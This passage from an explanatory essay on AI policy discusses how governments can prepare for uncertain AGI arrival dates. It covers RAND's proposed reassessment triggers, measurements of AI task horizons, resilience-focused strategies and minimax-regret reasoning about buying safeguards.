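Sarma and colleagues at RAND want governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. They separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and testing AI systems, from those that make sense only for certain arrival dates. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives later.

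For measures that depend on the date, they recommend agreeing in advance on triggers for reassessment. If AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research, a government should revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The right evidence varies by subject. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests before companies release it. Help for workers can be based on job losses, but a trigger has to leave enough time to respond, so governments have to set up retraining and unemployment insurance years earlier.

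It is hard to agree on whether a trigger has been met, as the software trigger shows. If time horizons keep growing at the pace of November 2026, leading models will be able to finish tasks that take a person two weeks by about March 2027. But on OpenAI's own research work, the horizon at 80% success was only about 16 minutes. As of January, METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The other trigger depends on AI companies reporting how much of their research they have automated, which Sarma and colleagues think they may be reluctant to do.

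Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone led to a dramatic change in policy. A trigger that only requires a review is easier to agree on, but a government can hold the review and still do nothing. The government could reduce that risk by stating beforehand which measures it would consider and how much time each would need.

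### Planning without probabilities

Some plans hardly depend on when AGI arrives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States take measures to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, such as making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Under this strategy, the country would neither race towards AGI nor try to slow it down.

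In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience. They describe what they see as the median outcome, in which AI resembles earlier technologies, but do not try to quantify probabilities. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. That harm would be serious, but a government cannot weigh it against the harm of being unprepared if it knows only the median outcome, just as a median date of six years was not enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

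One way to choose without probabilities is to minimize the largest possible regret. If the government buys the $1 billion safeguard and AGI comes late, it will have wasted $1 billion. If it doesn't buy the safeguard and AGI comes within two years, it will be $9 billion worse off than if it had. Minimizing regret therefore means buying, even if the chance of early arrival is one in a million. By this rule, a government should buy any single safeguard that could prevent more than twice its cost in damage.

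Sarma and colleagues see the same danger in the common argument that being unprepared for AGI is worse than preparing too early. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any precaution, while the losses precaution causes, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. Even a vague probability limits which precautions the argument can justify. A government that knows only that the chance of AGI within two years is between 1% and 5% can already turn down the safeguard and spend the $1 billion on something else.
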